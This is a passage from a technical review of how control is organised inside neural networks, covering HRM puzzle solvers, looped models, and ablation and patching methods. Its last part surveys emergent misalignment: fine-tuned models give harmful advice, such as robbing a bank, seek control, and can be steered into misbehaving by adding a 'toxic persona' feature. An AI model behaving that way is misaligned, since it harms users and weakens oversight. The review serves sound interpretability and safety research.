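Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, treated each pass as one application of an update rule and followed the state from pass to pass. On Sudokus as hard as those in its training set, HRM kept the right answer once it had found it. But it stayed stable on only about 75% of very easy puzzles, which had only one row or one cell missing, and it sometimes failed to solve a puzzle with a single empty cell.

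Ren and Liu trace this to the training data. HRM was trained only on extremely hard puzzles, so it had little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid alone. They added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in. This eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. They changed neither module, so the stability that Wang and colleagues had assumed depended partly on the training puzzles.

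The loss fell smoothly from pass to pass when averaged over many puzzles. On individual puzzles, it usually stayed level for several passes and then dropped suddenly to zero, or never dropped at all. In some failures the state wandered, and in others it settled at a *spurious fixed point*, where it stopped changing although the answer was wrong.

Ren and Liu tested whether such points attract nearby states by starting the network from many positions around a right answer and a wrong one. The state moved towards whichever was closer, with a clear boundary between the two regions. This is better evidence of attractors than an average of hidden states, although the test covered only a two-dimensional slice of the state space. Some states that started nearer the wrong answer escaped it after many passes, while others never did.

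Ren and Liu scored grids by counting the repeated digits in each row, column and box, so only a valid grid scores zero. Along the line from a wrong attractor to the right one, the score first rose slightly and then fell to zero. HRM may therefore get stuck on a wrong answer because moving toward the right one initially makes the score worse, though Ren and Liu don't claim that HRM minimises this score.

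If a run can get stuck, it makes sense to try several. One method relabels the digits consistently, for example by turning every 1 into a 4, solves the altered puzzles and translates the answers back. Another runs ten versions of the network saved at different times in training. Both methods take the most common answer among the runs that finish. Relabelling the digits raised accuracy to 73.2%, using the saved versions raised it to 64.2%, and all the changes together, including the easier training puzzles, raised it to 96.9%. On mazes, the two methods together raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%.

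These gains required no change to the two modules. They show that much of HRM's remaining error came from where its runs settled, and that convergence alone does not indicate a correct answer. Ren and Liu's results are also compatible with Jolicoeur-Martineau's objection, because a state can settle over many passes of the outer loop without reaching the equilibrium that the training shortcut assumes within each pass.

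### Loops without a separate controller

Looped language models also apply the same layers repeatedly, but they have no slow module. Most have a few ordinary layers at the beginning and end, and a block between them that runs many times. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran the blocks of four such models 128 times on mathematics questions and measured how far each layer's earlier states were from its final state. Three models (Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama with a loop added) quickly approached a fixed point, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

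Each layer in the loop has its own fixed point. Suppose the block has two layers, B₁ and B₂, and a full loop leaves X unchanged, so B₂(B₁(X)) = X. The state between the layers, Y = B₁(X), then also returns to itself after a full loop, so the activations cycle from X to Y and back. As the activations settled into this cycle, each layer's attention pattern became nearly constant from loop to loop.

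Convergence depended largely on *input injection*, feeding the original input back in at every loop. In untrained 12-layer models, most designs with input injection reached a stable fixed point, and none without it did. Ouro has no input injection, and its normalisation method was unstable even when Blayney and colleagues added input injection.

A one-number model shows why carrying over less of the old state can help. Suppose each loop changes the state x to ρx + e, where e is the input and ρ is the fraction of the old state carried over. If ρ is 0.25, x settles at about 1.33e. If ρ is 1, x grows forever. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with different values of ρ, using at most 16 loops. When they ran the version with ρ = 1 beyond 16 loops, its state kept growing and its predictions got worse. The version with ρ = 0.25 stayed steady.

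The training procedure matters too. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained models to use exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. The extra loops raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by over 25% in models trained by backpropagating the loss through all five loops, but by at most 2% in models trained by backpropagating it through only the last two. Even in models that converge, different words in a sentence settle after different numbers of loops, and not always in reading order.

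Fixed points in these models therefore come from the loop's design and the model's training, without a second module. Control inside the block could still be hierarchical, since a single layer or attention head could control the rest. Blayney and colleagues found a hierarchy of stages, with different layers settling into different roles, but not a hierarchy of control.

### What rebuilding the model leaves open

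HRM converges on many puzzles, but its convergence is no evidence that the hierarchy was responsible. Networks without a separate slow module solved as many puzzles or more, and looped language models also reach fixed points without one.

ARC Prize, Ge and colleagues, and Jolicoeur-Martineau all trained new networks. Their results show that these puzzles don't require a separate slow module, but not how control works inside an HRM that has one. Silencing H in a trained HRM would ruin its answers, because the output network reads them from z_H. This would show that H is necessary, but not that H directs L's search. A better test would be to change z_H partway through a run and check whether L's next equilibrium shifts in a predictable way.

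The results also come from small networks and a few kinds of puzzle. ARC Prize still measured a small advantage for HRM over the plain transformer, and a slow module might help more on tasks that unfold over longer periods. We can't learn from HRM whether hierarchies arise in networks designed without one. Its engineers chose which module would be slow before training, so a hierarchy that emerged from training alone could involve quite different components.

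## Interventions that tell distributed from hierarchical control

Rebuilding HRM without its slow module showed what the puzzles require, but to find out what controls a trained network, researchers have to intervene on that network. They can remove components, keep only a few, transplant activity from another run, or disturb the starting state. Any of these methods can give a wrong answer, so a convincing case for distributed or hierarchical control needs several.

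### Removing components

Ablation requires a behaviour that researchers can score, such as accuracy on a set of questions. A careful experiment has four steps:

1. Remove one component, score the network and put the component back. The fall in the score is that component's effect. Repeat this for every component.
2. Rank the components by effect.
3. Remove the top component, then the top two, the top three and so on. Score the network each time on inputs that played no part in the ranking.
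4. At each size, remove many random sets with the same number of components of each type from each layer.

Plotting the score against the number of components removed gives an *ablation curve*. Under hierarchical control, the curve falls steeply when the ranked components are removed, while removing random sets does little damage. Under distributed control, removing ranked or random sets does similar damage. That damage is not always gradual, and Network A kept its attractor until half its units were silent.

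The random sets have to match the ranked set by layer because some layers matter for almost everything a network does. If the ten top-ranked heads are all in the second layer, a fair comparison uses ten other heads from that layer. Nineteen random sets are enough for a rough test, because a ranked set no more important than the random ones would do the most damage of the twenty only 5% of the time.

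Researchers "remove" a component by replacing its output. Zero is the simplest replacement, but later layers may never have received a zero from that component. Researchers also use the component's average output or, in *resample ablation*, its output for an unrelated input.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, removed growing sets of hidden units from small networks trained to classify handwritten digits. Each network had 200 hidden units and over 90% accuracy, but only some were trained with a penalty on large weights. Removing the 40 units that contributed most reduced the penalised networks to chance accuracy, while the unpenalised ones still classified about half the digits correctly. Removing the other 160 units instead made no difference to the penalised networks and slightly reduced the accuracy of the unpenalised ones. Networks can therefore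 converge on the same answers but differ greatly in how many units produce them.

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports that in earlier experiments that removed one unit at a time from image classifiers, most removals had little effect on accuracy. A unit's preference for one class of image was also a poor predictor of its importance. These results fit distributed control, but a network with a few important units that had backups would give the same results.

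### Reducing the effects to one number

Curves are awkward to compare across networks, so it helps to summarise the effects of single components. If eᵢ is the effect of component i, the *participation ratio* is

PR = (Σeᵢ)² / Σeᵢ².

If 100 components each have an effect of 1, the ratio is 100²/100 = 100. Now suppose the effects total 1, with one component contributing 0.5 and the other 99 sharing the rest equally. Each small effect is about 0.005, so the squares add up to about 0.2525 and the ratio is 1/0.2525, or about 4.

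That doesn't mean the second network has four important components. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) compares the ratio with another measure of spread, exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is each item's share of the total. The two measures agree when K items are equal and the rest are zero. For the network with one dominant component, the exponential measure gives about 20 because it is less sensitive to the largest share. Both measures are useful mainly for comparing networks measured in the same way.

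Removing a component sometimes improves the score, which makes its effect negative. Two effects of 1 and −1 would then give a ratio of zero. *Information Flow in Interaction Networks* (2011) avoids this by using absolute values, but that makes the ratio sensitive to noise. Suppose one component has an effect of 1 and 999 others have none, but measurement error makes each of the 999 appear to have an effect of 0.01 or −0.01. With absolute values, the ratio is about 110, even though only one component has any effect.

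Many papers, including the one that introduced HRM, calculate the participation ratio from activity instead of from effects. Calculated this way, the ratio counts directions of activity and doesn't measure control. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), networks with the same 64 active units had ratios ranging from about 11 in those that had mastered the task to about 31 in those that were stuck. Only a ratio calculated from each unit's effect on the others would separate networks A and B, giving 100 for A and 1 for B.

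### Keeping only a small set

The opposite experiment removes everything except a chosen set to test whether that set is enough on its own. *Emergent Sparsity* runs both tests on each of two layers, silencing first the inactive units and then the active ones. If the network falls to random play without its active units, the information it needs passes through them, but if nothing changes, the concentration of activity was incidental.

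When a small set of components reproduces the behaviour alone, and random sets of the same size and from the same layers don't, the behaviour depends on few components. If the small set fails to reproduce it, the result is harder to interpret. A thermostat controls a heating system but can't warm a house without the boiler. Similarly, a few components might direct the rest of a network and still produce nothing without it. Removing most of a network also gives the remaining components inputs unlike any they received in training, so they may fail for that reason alone.

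### Transplanting activity between runs

Activation patching leaves the rest of the network in place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe one version, Causal Tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues had developed to find where language models store facts:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activity. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
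2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one word and in a few neighbouring layers, replace the activity with the recorded activity from the first run.
4. Divide the rise in the probability of "Seattle" by 0.922, the whole amount lost. The result is the fraction that the transplant restored.

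Copying activity from an undamaged run into a damaged one tests whether that activity is enough to restore the answer. Copying damaged activity into an undamaged run tests whether the activity it replaces is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a network stores two copies of a fact, for example, either copy could be enough to produce the answer, so losing only one would not remove it.

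To study control, it is better to use two intact runs with different outcomes, such as one where the model writes English and one where it writes Chinese. If copying the activity of three heads from the Chinese run into the English run makes the model switch to Chinese, those heads carry enough information to determine the language.

Components that change the output when their activity is transplanted may still control nothing else. A component just before the output can carry the finished answer, so transplanting its activity changes the output but leaves the rest of the network as it was. Researchers therefore have to record the other components too. Hierarchical control predicts that many of them will shift towards their activity in the donor run. Moving a component only halfway towards its donor activity should have an intermediate effect or, if the network has two basins, the outcome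 should switch at a consistent transplant size.

### Disturbing the starting state

In a recurrent network with several attractors, a component can also exert control by determining which basin the network starts in. To test this, a researcher starts the network near a boundary between basins and changes the initial activity of one component. The researcher then releases the component, lets the network settle and records the attractor. The researcher repeats this many times with different components and starting states, and measures each component's effect as the fraction of runs in which changing it changed the final attractor.

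Under distributed control, it should matter little which component is disturbed. The outcome depends only on the mean in network A and only on unit 1 in network B. Each disturbance should be proportional to the unit's normal variation, because a disturbance of 1 is enormous for a unit that normally varies by 0.1 and trivial for one that varies by 10. The starting state also matters, because deep inside a basin no small disturbance changes the outcome, so every component appears to have no influence.

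A single pass through a transformer has no attractors to settle into. The nearest equivalent test is to change one component at an early word and let the model continue writing, much as Finlayson and colleagues did with a direction in their refusal experiment.

### Backups that hide each other

Suppose that either of two components can control a behaviour alone, and 98 others have no effect on it. Removing both destroys the behaviour, but removing just one changes nothing because the other is still there. All 100 single-component effects are therefore zero, so the participation ratio is 0/0 and a ranking by effect can't put the pair at the top. Random sets usually miss the pair too. A set of ten components includes both only 0.9% of the time, and a set of fifty includes both 25% of the time.

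The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the gains from a cooperative game, gives credit to both. The calculation starts with every component removed and puts them back one at a time in some order. Each component gets credit for the rise in the score when it returns. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all n! possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)].

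Here S is the set of components restored before i, V is the score, and the sum runs over all the orders of restoration. If the intact network scores 1, whichever member of the pair is restored first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. Each is first in half of the orders, so each has a value of ½. The other 98 components have a value of 0. The participation ratio of these values is 1²/(¼ + ¼) = 2, which is the correct number of controllers.

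The split is equal because, as *Neuron Shapley* (2020) shows, two units always receive the same value if they contribute equally to every possible set of the others. But two units can have equal values without being backups for each other. Their contributions might add up, or the behaviour might need both of them.

| Arrangement of the pair | Loss from removing one | Gain from restoring one after removing both | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each |
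|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Each contributes half | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The first two columns of numbers distinguish the three cases, but researchers have to know which pair to test, and a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions can't reveal redundancy and that finding it requires analyzing pairs.

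Even individual Shapley values take a lot of computation, so researchers estimate them from a sample of orders. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders for Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 *experts*, blocks that each process only some of the tokens. This took nearly nine days on one processor. On school mathematics problems, removing the 40 experts with the highest values reduced accuracy from about 65% to zero, while removing the 70 with the lowest values reduced it by 14%. One expert in an early layer mattered for all the tasks they tested, and the model performed almost as well without the other seven in that layer.

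The experts' contributions are clearly unequal, but this doesn't show that the top contributors are controllers. Mixtral has a separate routing network that picks two of the eight experts in each layer for every token. An expert could contribute a lot just because the router often picks it, and the experiment didn't change the router.

Training can also create redundancy. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) reports that small networks trained with more dropout could lose more of their least synergistic units (those whose information is most available elsewhere) without harm.

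### When later layers compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that language models can make up for a missing part even when trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time as a 7-billion-parameter model completed factual statements, then compared two effects on the score of the model's preferred word. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds to that score while every other layer stays as it was. The *total effect* is the change in that score when later layers can adjust.

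For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though losing a layer could also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Late feedforward layers, which had been lowering the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these responses offset about 70% of the loss.

Only the first of these responses is a backup. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, explain the second with a simple case. An early component adds 1 to a word's score, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though the later component has not taken over the early one's function.

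Rushing and Nanda extended the work from whole layers to single heads, and from factual statements to ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Normalisation alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, by a measure they describe as a rough guide.

Normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division shrinks the remaining contributions less. Suppose a head supplies 0.5 of a word's score of 10, and removing it raises the other contributions by 2%. The score falls to 9.69 instead of 9.5, so normalisation offsets nearly two-fifths of the loss without any component responding to the removal.

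The few neurons responsible for the repair varied from one occasion to the next. When Rushing and Nanda removed a head from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of the head's effect. In a smaller model, though, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair for more than 16% of the words. Repair could therefore appear to depend on a few neurons in an experiment on one sentence, but would appear to involve a large population when averaged over many sentences.

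More recent work suggests that some of this behaviour has little to do with damage. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other's outputs during normal use in five of seven model families, all but GPT-2 and Phi. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added something similar. They caution that complete removal puts a model in an unnatural state, so the response to removal may have a different cause.

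Their measurements also fit Finlayson and colleagues' attribution of error correction to feedforward layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, feedforward outputs tended to oppose the outputs of the attention and feedforward layers just before them, while attention outputs tended to reinforce one another. However, cancelling the previous layer's output is not the same as returning a disturbed state to a natural region.

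Researchers can prevent compensation by holding the later layers' outputs at their values from a normal run. This measures the removed component's direct effect, but it also blocks the component's influence on later layers, and a controller would work through that influence. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. A controller near the input would look important by its total effect but not by its direct effect, so an experiment needs both measures, and ideally a third run that freezes only the components suspected of compensating.

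### Blocks, neurons and directions

The answer also depends on what counts as one component. Suppose only one block in a network affects a task, a feedforward block whose 8,000 neurons contribute equally. The participation ratio is 1 if the researcher removes whole blocks and 8,000 if they remove individual neurons. If all the neurons write along the same direction, removing directions gives 1 again.

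Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much this choice matters. They studied *circuits*, small sets of components that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour, in five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated every component's effect and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained the components found in at least half of these example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole feedforward blocks as components, and once with individual feedforward neurons.

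Li and Subramani call a circuit *consistent* if the same components recur from example to example. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the components were heads and blocks, and 3.9% when they were neurons.

A *specific* circuit matters more for its own task than for others. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and blocks reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The circuits were therefore either consistent or specific, but not both. Features that a separate network extracts from the activations are an intermediate unit, and in one model they behaved much like neurons.

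Seventeen components in a Llama model belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were feedforward blocks and three were attention heads, one of them an attention sink. These shared components are necessary, but there is no evidence that they determine what the model does. Addition was the clearest exception to the general pattern. When Li and Subramani compared its circuit with those of other tasks and removed only the unshared components, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

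Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between the components used for addition and science questions, so shared components may only be general-purpose. This weakens an older argument about convergence from Jack Merullo and colleagues, who in 2024 reported a 78% overlap in the attention heads that GPT-2 Medium used for two language tasks and took it as evidence of a common algorithm.

The circuits also depend on the estimation method. For the same task, two fast approximations to activation patching found circuits with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of these methods found circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani's random sets matched the circuits in size and component type but not in layer, so part of a circuit's apparent importance could come from the layers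 it occupies. Their comparison between tasks avoids this problem because it doesn't use the random sets.

### Places where an edit works

Hase and colleagues tested whether the layer that stores a fact is the best place to change it. They used Causal Tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then edited the feedforward weights at different layers to make the model give a chosen false answer instead.

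Tracing did not help in choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

The main editing method succeeded almost completely at every layer except the last, which left little variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and data. A likely reason is that an edit can add a strong new signal anywhere that later layers will use it, without locating the old fact.

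Wang and Veitch later found the same problem with attention heads (*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, 2025). They began with the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed pattern to those heads made a model more truthful, and doing the same to random heads worked much less well. This looked like good evidence that truthfulness was localised.

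Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the chosen 16, and both nearly matched an edit spread over all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own. None of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

An optimised edit shows what a component can make the network do, but not what the component does in normal use. It is a poor test of hierarchical control because many components may be able to redirect the output when they all feed into a shared stream. Transplants of natural activity are better evidence, provided that the same transplants in matched random components don't have the same effect.

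### Changing one possible cause at a time

These interventions apply to a single network, so they can't explain why several networks are alike. Testing for a shared cause requires new training runs:

1. Train several networks with the same data, architecture and starting weights, varying only the order of the examples. Their similarity is the reference level.
2. Change the starting model and keep everything else. If the networks descend from one pretrained model, use another that someone trained independently.
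3. Change the data and keep everything else.
4. Change the architecture and keep the data. Start all these networks from random weights, because two architectures can't share a starting model.
5. Measure the similarity of untrained networks, and of linear models trained on the same data.

Suppose the similarity score is 0.90 at the reference level, 0.88 with a new starting model, 0.85 with a new architecture and 0.40 with new data. If untrained networks score 0.35, the data account for nearly all the similarity that training produced. Different datasets can have much in common, though, especially if both come from the web, so a small drop in step 3 wouldn't rule out the data as the cause. Keeping the same inputs but shuffling the correct answers would help separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of the task.

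Untrained networks show what the architecture produces by itself. Linear models show what the data can produce without hidden units, and they turned out to follow nearly the same training paths as deep networks. However, a linear model might follow a similar path for a different reason, and an untrained network might lack a similarity that the architecture makes almost inevitable once training begins.

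Patrawala and colleagues combine several of these checks. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. The similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so chance probably doesn't explain why they partly cancel each other. This cancellation was missing from an OLMo model after 5% of its training and began to appear by 21%, so the architecture alone didn't produce it.

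But both layers could still have been responding to the same earlier signal in the network. Changing the strength of the first layer's output, while leaving the earlier signal alone, changed the second layer's response, which is direct evidence that the first layer affects the second.

### Predictions for each test

A shared cause is compatible with either distributed or hierarchical control, so it implies nothing about the results of tests inside a single network. The two kinds of control imply particular results for comparisons between networks only under further assumptions.

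| Test | Distributed control | Hierarchical control | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one component | Small loss, whichever component it is | Large loss for a controller, unless it has a backup or later layers compensate | No prediction |
| Remove growing sets | Ranked sets do about as much damage as random sets matched by layer | A small ranked set does far more damage than matched random sets | No prediction |
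| Participation ratio of effects, with backups accounted for | Close to the number of components | Close to the number of controllers | No prediction |
| Keep only a small set | The behaviour fails | The behaviour survives if the controllers can produce it without the rest | No prediction |
| Transplant natural activity | The outcome shifts in proportion to the number of components, or switches once enough have moved | A few components switch the outcome and change the activity of the rest | No prediction |
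| Disturb the starting state | The total disturbance matters, not which components receive it | Only disturbances that reach the controllers change the basin | No prediction |
| Change the data, architecture or starting model separately | Similarity survives if the same collective variable forms | Similarity survives if equivalent controllers form | Similarity drops when the responsible factor changes |
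| Compare with untrained networks | No similarity if it depends on learned cooperation | No similarity if it depends on learned controllers | Similarity is already present if the architecture causes it |
| Compare with linear models | No similarity if it depends on cooperation among hidden units | No similarity if it depends on hidden controllers | Similarity appears if the data cause it |

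## Fine-tuned models that converge on the same misaligned behaviour

Emergent misalignment is one of the few cases where researchers have traced convergence from behaviour to individual components. It occurs when fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples about a narrow subject makes it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Models fine-tuned on different subjects often misbehave in similar ways, which raises the question of whether the same few components are responsible in each.

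### From bad advice to bad behaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

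*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice in the same fields had no such effect.

The models' behaviour converges only partly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice made directly harmful recommendations. Measurements of the effect can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment and at first found that about 40 good examples were enough to reverse it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and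 the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they matched the lengths.

### One direction in several models

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues asked whether models trained on different harmful data also represent misalignment in the same way. They used LoRA to fine-tune one Qwen2.5 model on several datasets. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated one direction per layer by subtracting the average activation for aligned behaviour from the average for misaligned behaviour.

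According to Nadaf, the cosine similarity between different models' directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers, while random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.014. Nadaf also compared three published fine-tunes using a related measure and got 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

Soligo and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Removing one model's layer-24 direction from the activations at every layer reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it only at layer 24 reduced the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data with other LoRA settings eliminated 90% and 78% of their misaligned answers.

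This is strong evidence that misalignment in these models depends on few directions, but not that few components are responsible. One of Soligo's models had an adapter that could write along only one direction, which had a similarity of 0.04 to the shared direction. Later parts of the model therefore apparently converted the adapter's direction into the shared one.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found shared directions by another method. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour.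 In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with a single feature raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62%.

### Where the models stop sharing a direction

The best evidence against one general direction comes from changing the format of the training data from advice to code. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, confirmed that models trained on different kinds of advice have similar directions. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions.

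Those datasets differ in both format and subject, so Li and colleagues also rewrote the bad medical advice as short programs with the same content. In a Qwen model, the direction from the rewritten data had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the original medical advice. Across the datasets they rewrote, switching to the less effective format roughly halved the rate of misalignment.

Removing the wrong direction can increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

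A direction can therefore control misalignment in several models without being common to all misaligned models. Li and colleagues explain the effect by similarity to the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test question was to the training examples. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This supports a shared cause, because datasets in similar formats would affect similar questions.

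There is little evidence so far that models with different ancestors share the direction. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language*, fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code and counted how often code appeared in their answers to 115 prompts. Subtracting a Llama model's own direction reduced the count from 83 to 32. Syed then used linear maps to translate directions from one family to another. Six of the twelve translated directions also reduced the count substantially, but in each case at least one control, such as a random direction, had at least half the effect. Code in answers is also only a rough proxy for harmful behaviour.

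### Three heads in every top five

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components behind the shared direction. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They then searched each model for the attention heads that contributed most to its direction:

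1. Give the model 50 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, and average the difference in activations to get the direction.
2. Choose a layer where the fine-tuned model's activations lie clearly further along the direction than the original model's. Layer 23, counting from zero, worked for all three.
3. Run the original model on a question, but replace one head's output with the same head's output in the fine-tuned model. Measure how much closer the state at layer 23 gets to the direction.
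4. Repeat this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and rank them by their average effect.

Three heads, two from layer 21 and one from layer 18, appeared in the top five for all three models. If each top five were a random draw, the chance of all three sharing even one head would be below 1 in 1,000. The full rankings agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.60.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those from the original model while the fine-tuned model wrote answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads matched by layer. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

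| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every model, replacing the top five heads left fewer misaligned answers than replacing any of the ten random sets. The answers were no less coherent, and scores on a 30-question mathematics test changed by at most one question.

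To find out whether the three common heads do similar work in each model, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted their activity between models. They measured each model's preference S, which is how much more probable the model finds a prewritten misaligned answer than an aligned one, using the average log-probability per token. The recovered fraction is

(S_donor − S_original) / (S_own − S_original),

where the subscripts show whether the three heads' activity comes from another fine-tuned model, the original model or the target itself. The average fraction ranged from 0.59, for medical activity in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports activity in the medical model. A value above 1 means that the transplanted activity had a larger effect than the model's own.

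These are fractions of the three heads' effect on a preference, not of the misaligned answers that a model writes. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a model on good medical advice, and that model would be a useful control donor. If its activity restored the preference just as well, the effect would have little to do with misalignment.

### Controllers or a bottleneck

The replacement experiment is good evidence against fully distributed control. Replacing five heads, 1.4% of those ranked, eliminated 41%, 75% and 73% of the misaligned answers in the three models. Replacing randomly chosen heads reduced misalignment slightly in the medical model and, on average, not at all in the other two.

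Much of the misalignment remained, however. Haseeb and Tahir closed only about 22%, 48% and 52% of the average gap along the direction at layer 23 when they transplanted all five heads' activity into the original model. The search also left out feedforward blocks and later heads, although fine-tuning had changed both. Some of the remaining misalignment could come from these components, or from later layers compensating for the replaced heads.

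The five heads may also just pass on changes made in earlier components. Suppose 100 earlier components each move the residual stream by 0.01 in the same direction, and one head in layer 21 reads the total and copies it onward. Replacing that head's output with the original model's would remove the whole effect, even if fine-tuning had left the head's weights unchanged. The head would be a bottleneck for a change distributed across the 100 earlier components.

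Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method captures such upstream differences and doesn't isolate the weight changes responsible. One way to isolate them would be to add only the five heads' weight changes to the original model. If it then gave misaligned answers, the heads would be a source of the misalignment. Another test would be to transplant all five heads' activity into the original model while it writes. They measured how this kind of transplant affects the direction, but not whether it makes the original model misbehave or changes the activity of its other components, as it should if the heads are controllers.

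In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) provide evidence for both explanations from training experiments. They selected a small set of features in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that could induce or suppress misalignment, then fine-tuned the model with an extra penalty on changes in these features. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty was relu(z − z₀)², where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained and z₀ is its activity in the original model. This penalty is zero unless training raises z above z₀.

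Features selected using bad financial advice reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six fields, while the model's success at giving the bad advice it was trained to give fell by only about 4%. But the misalignment could return with longer training, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence consistent with other features or layers taking over. A few features can therefore be the usual route to misalignment even when other routes exist.

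### What the common starting model explains

All three of Haseeb and Tahir's models started from the same weights, which alone could make the same heads important in each.

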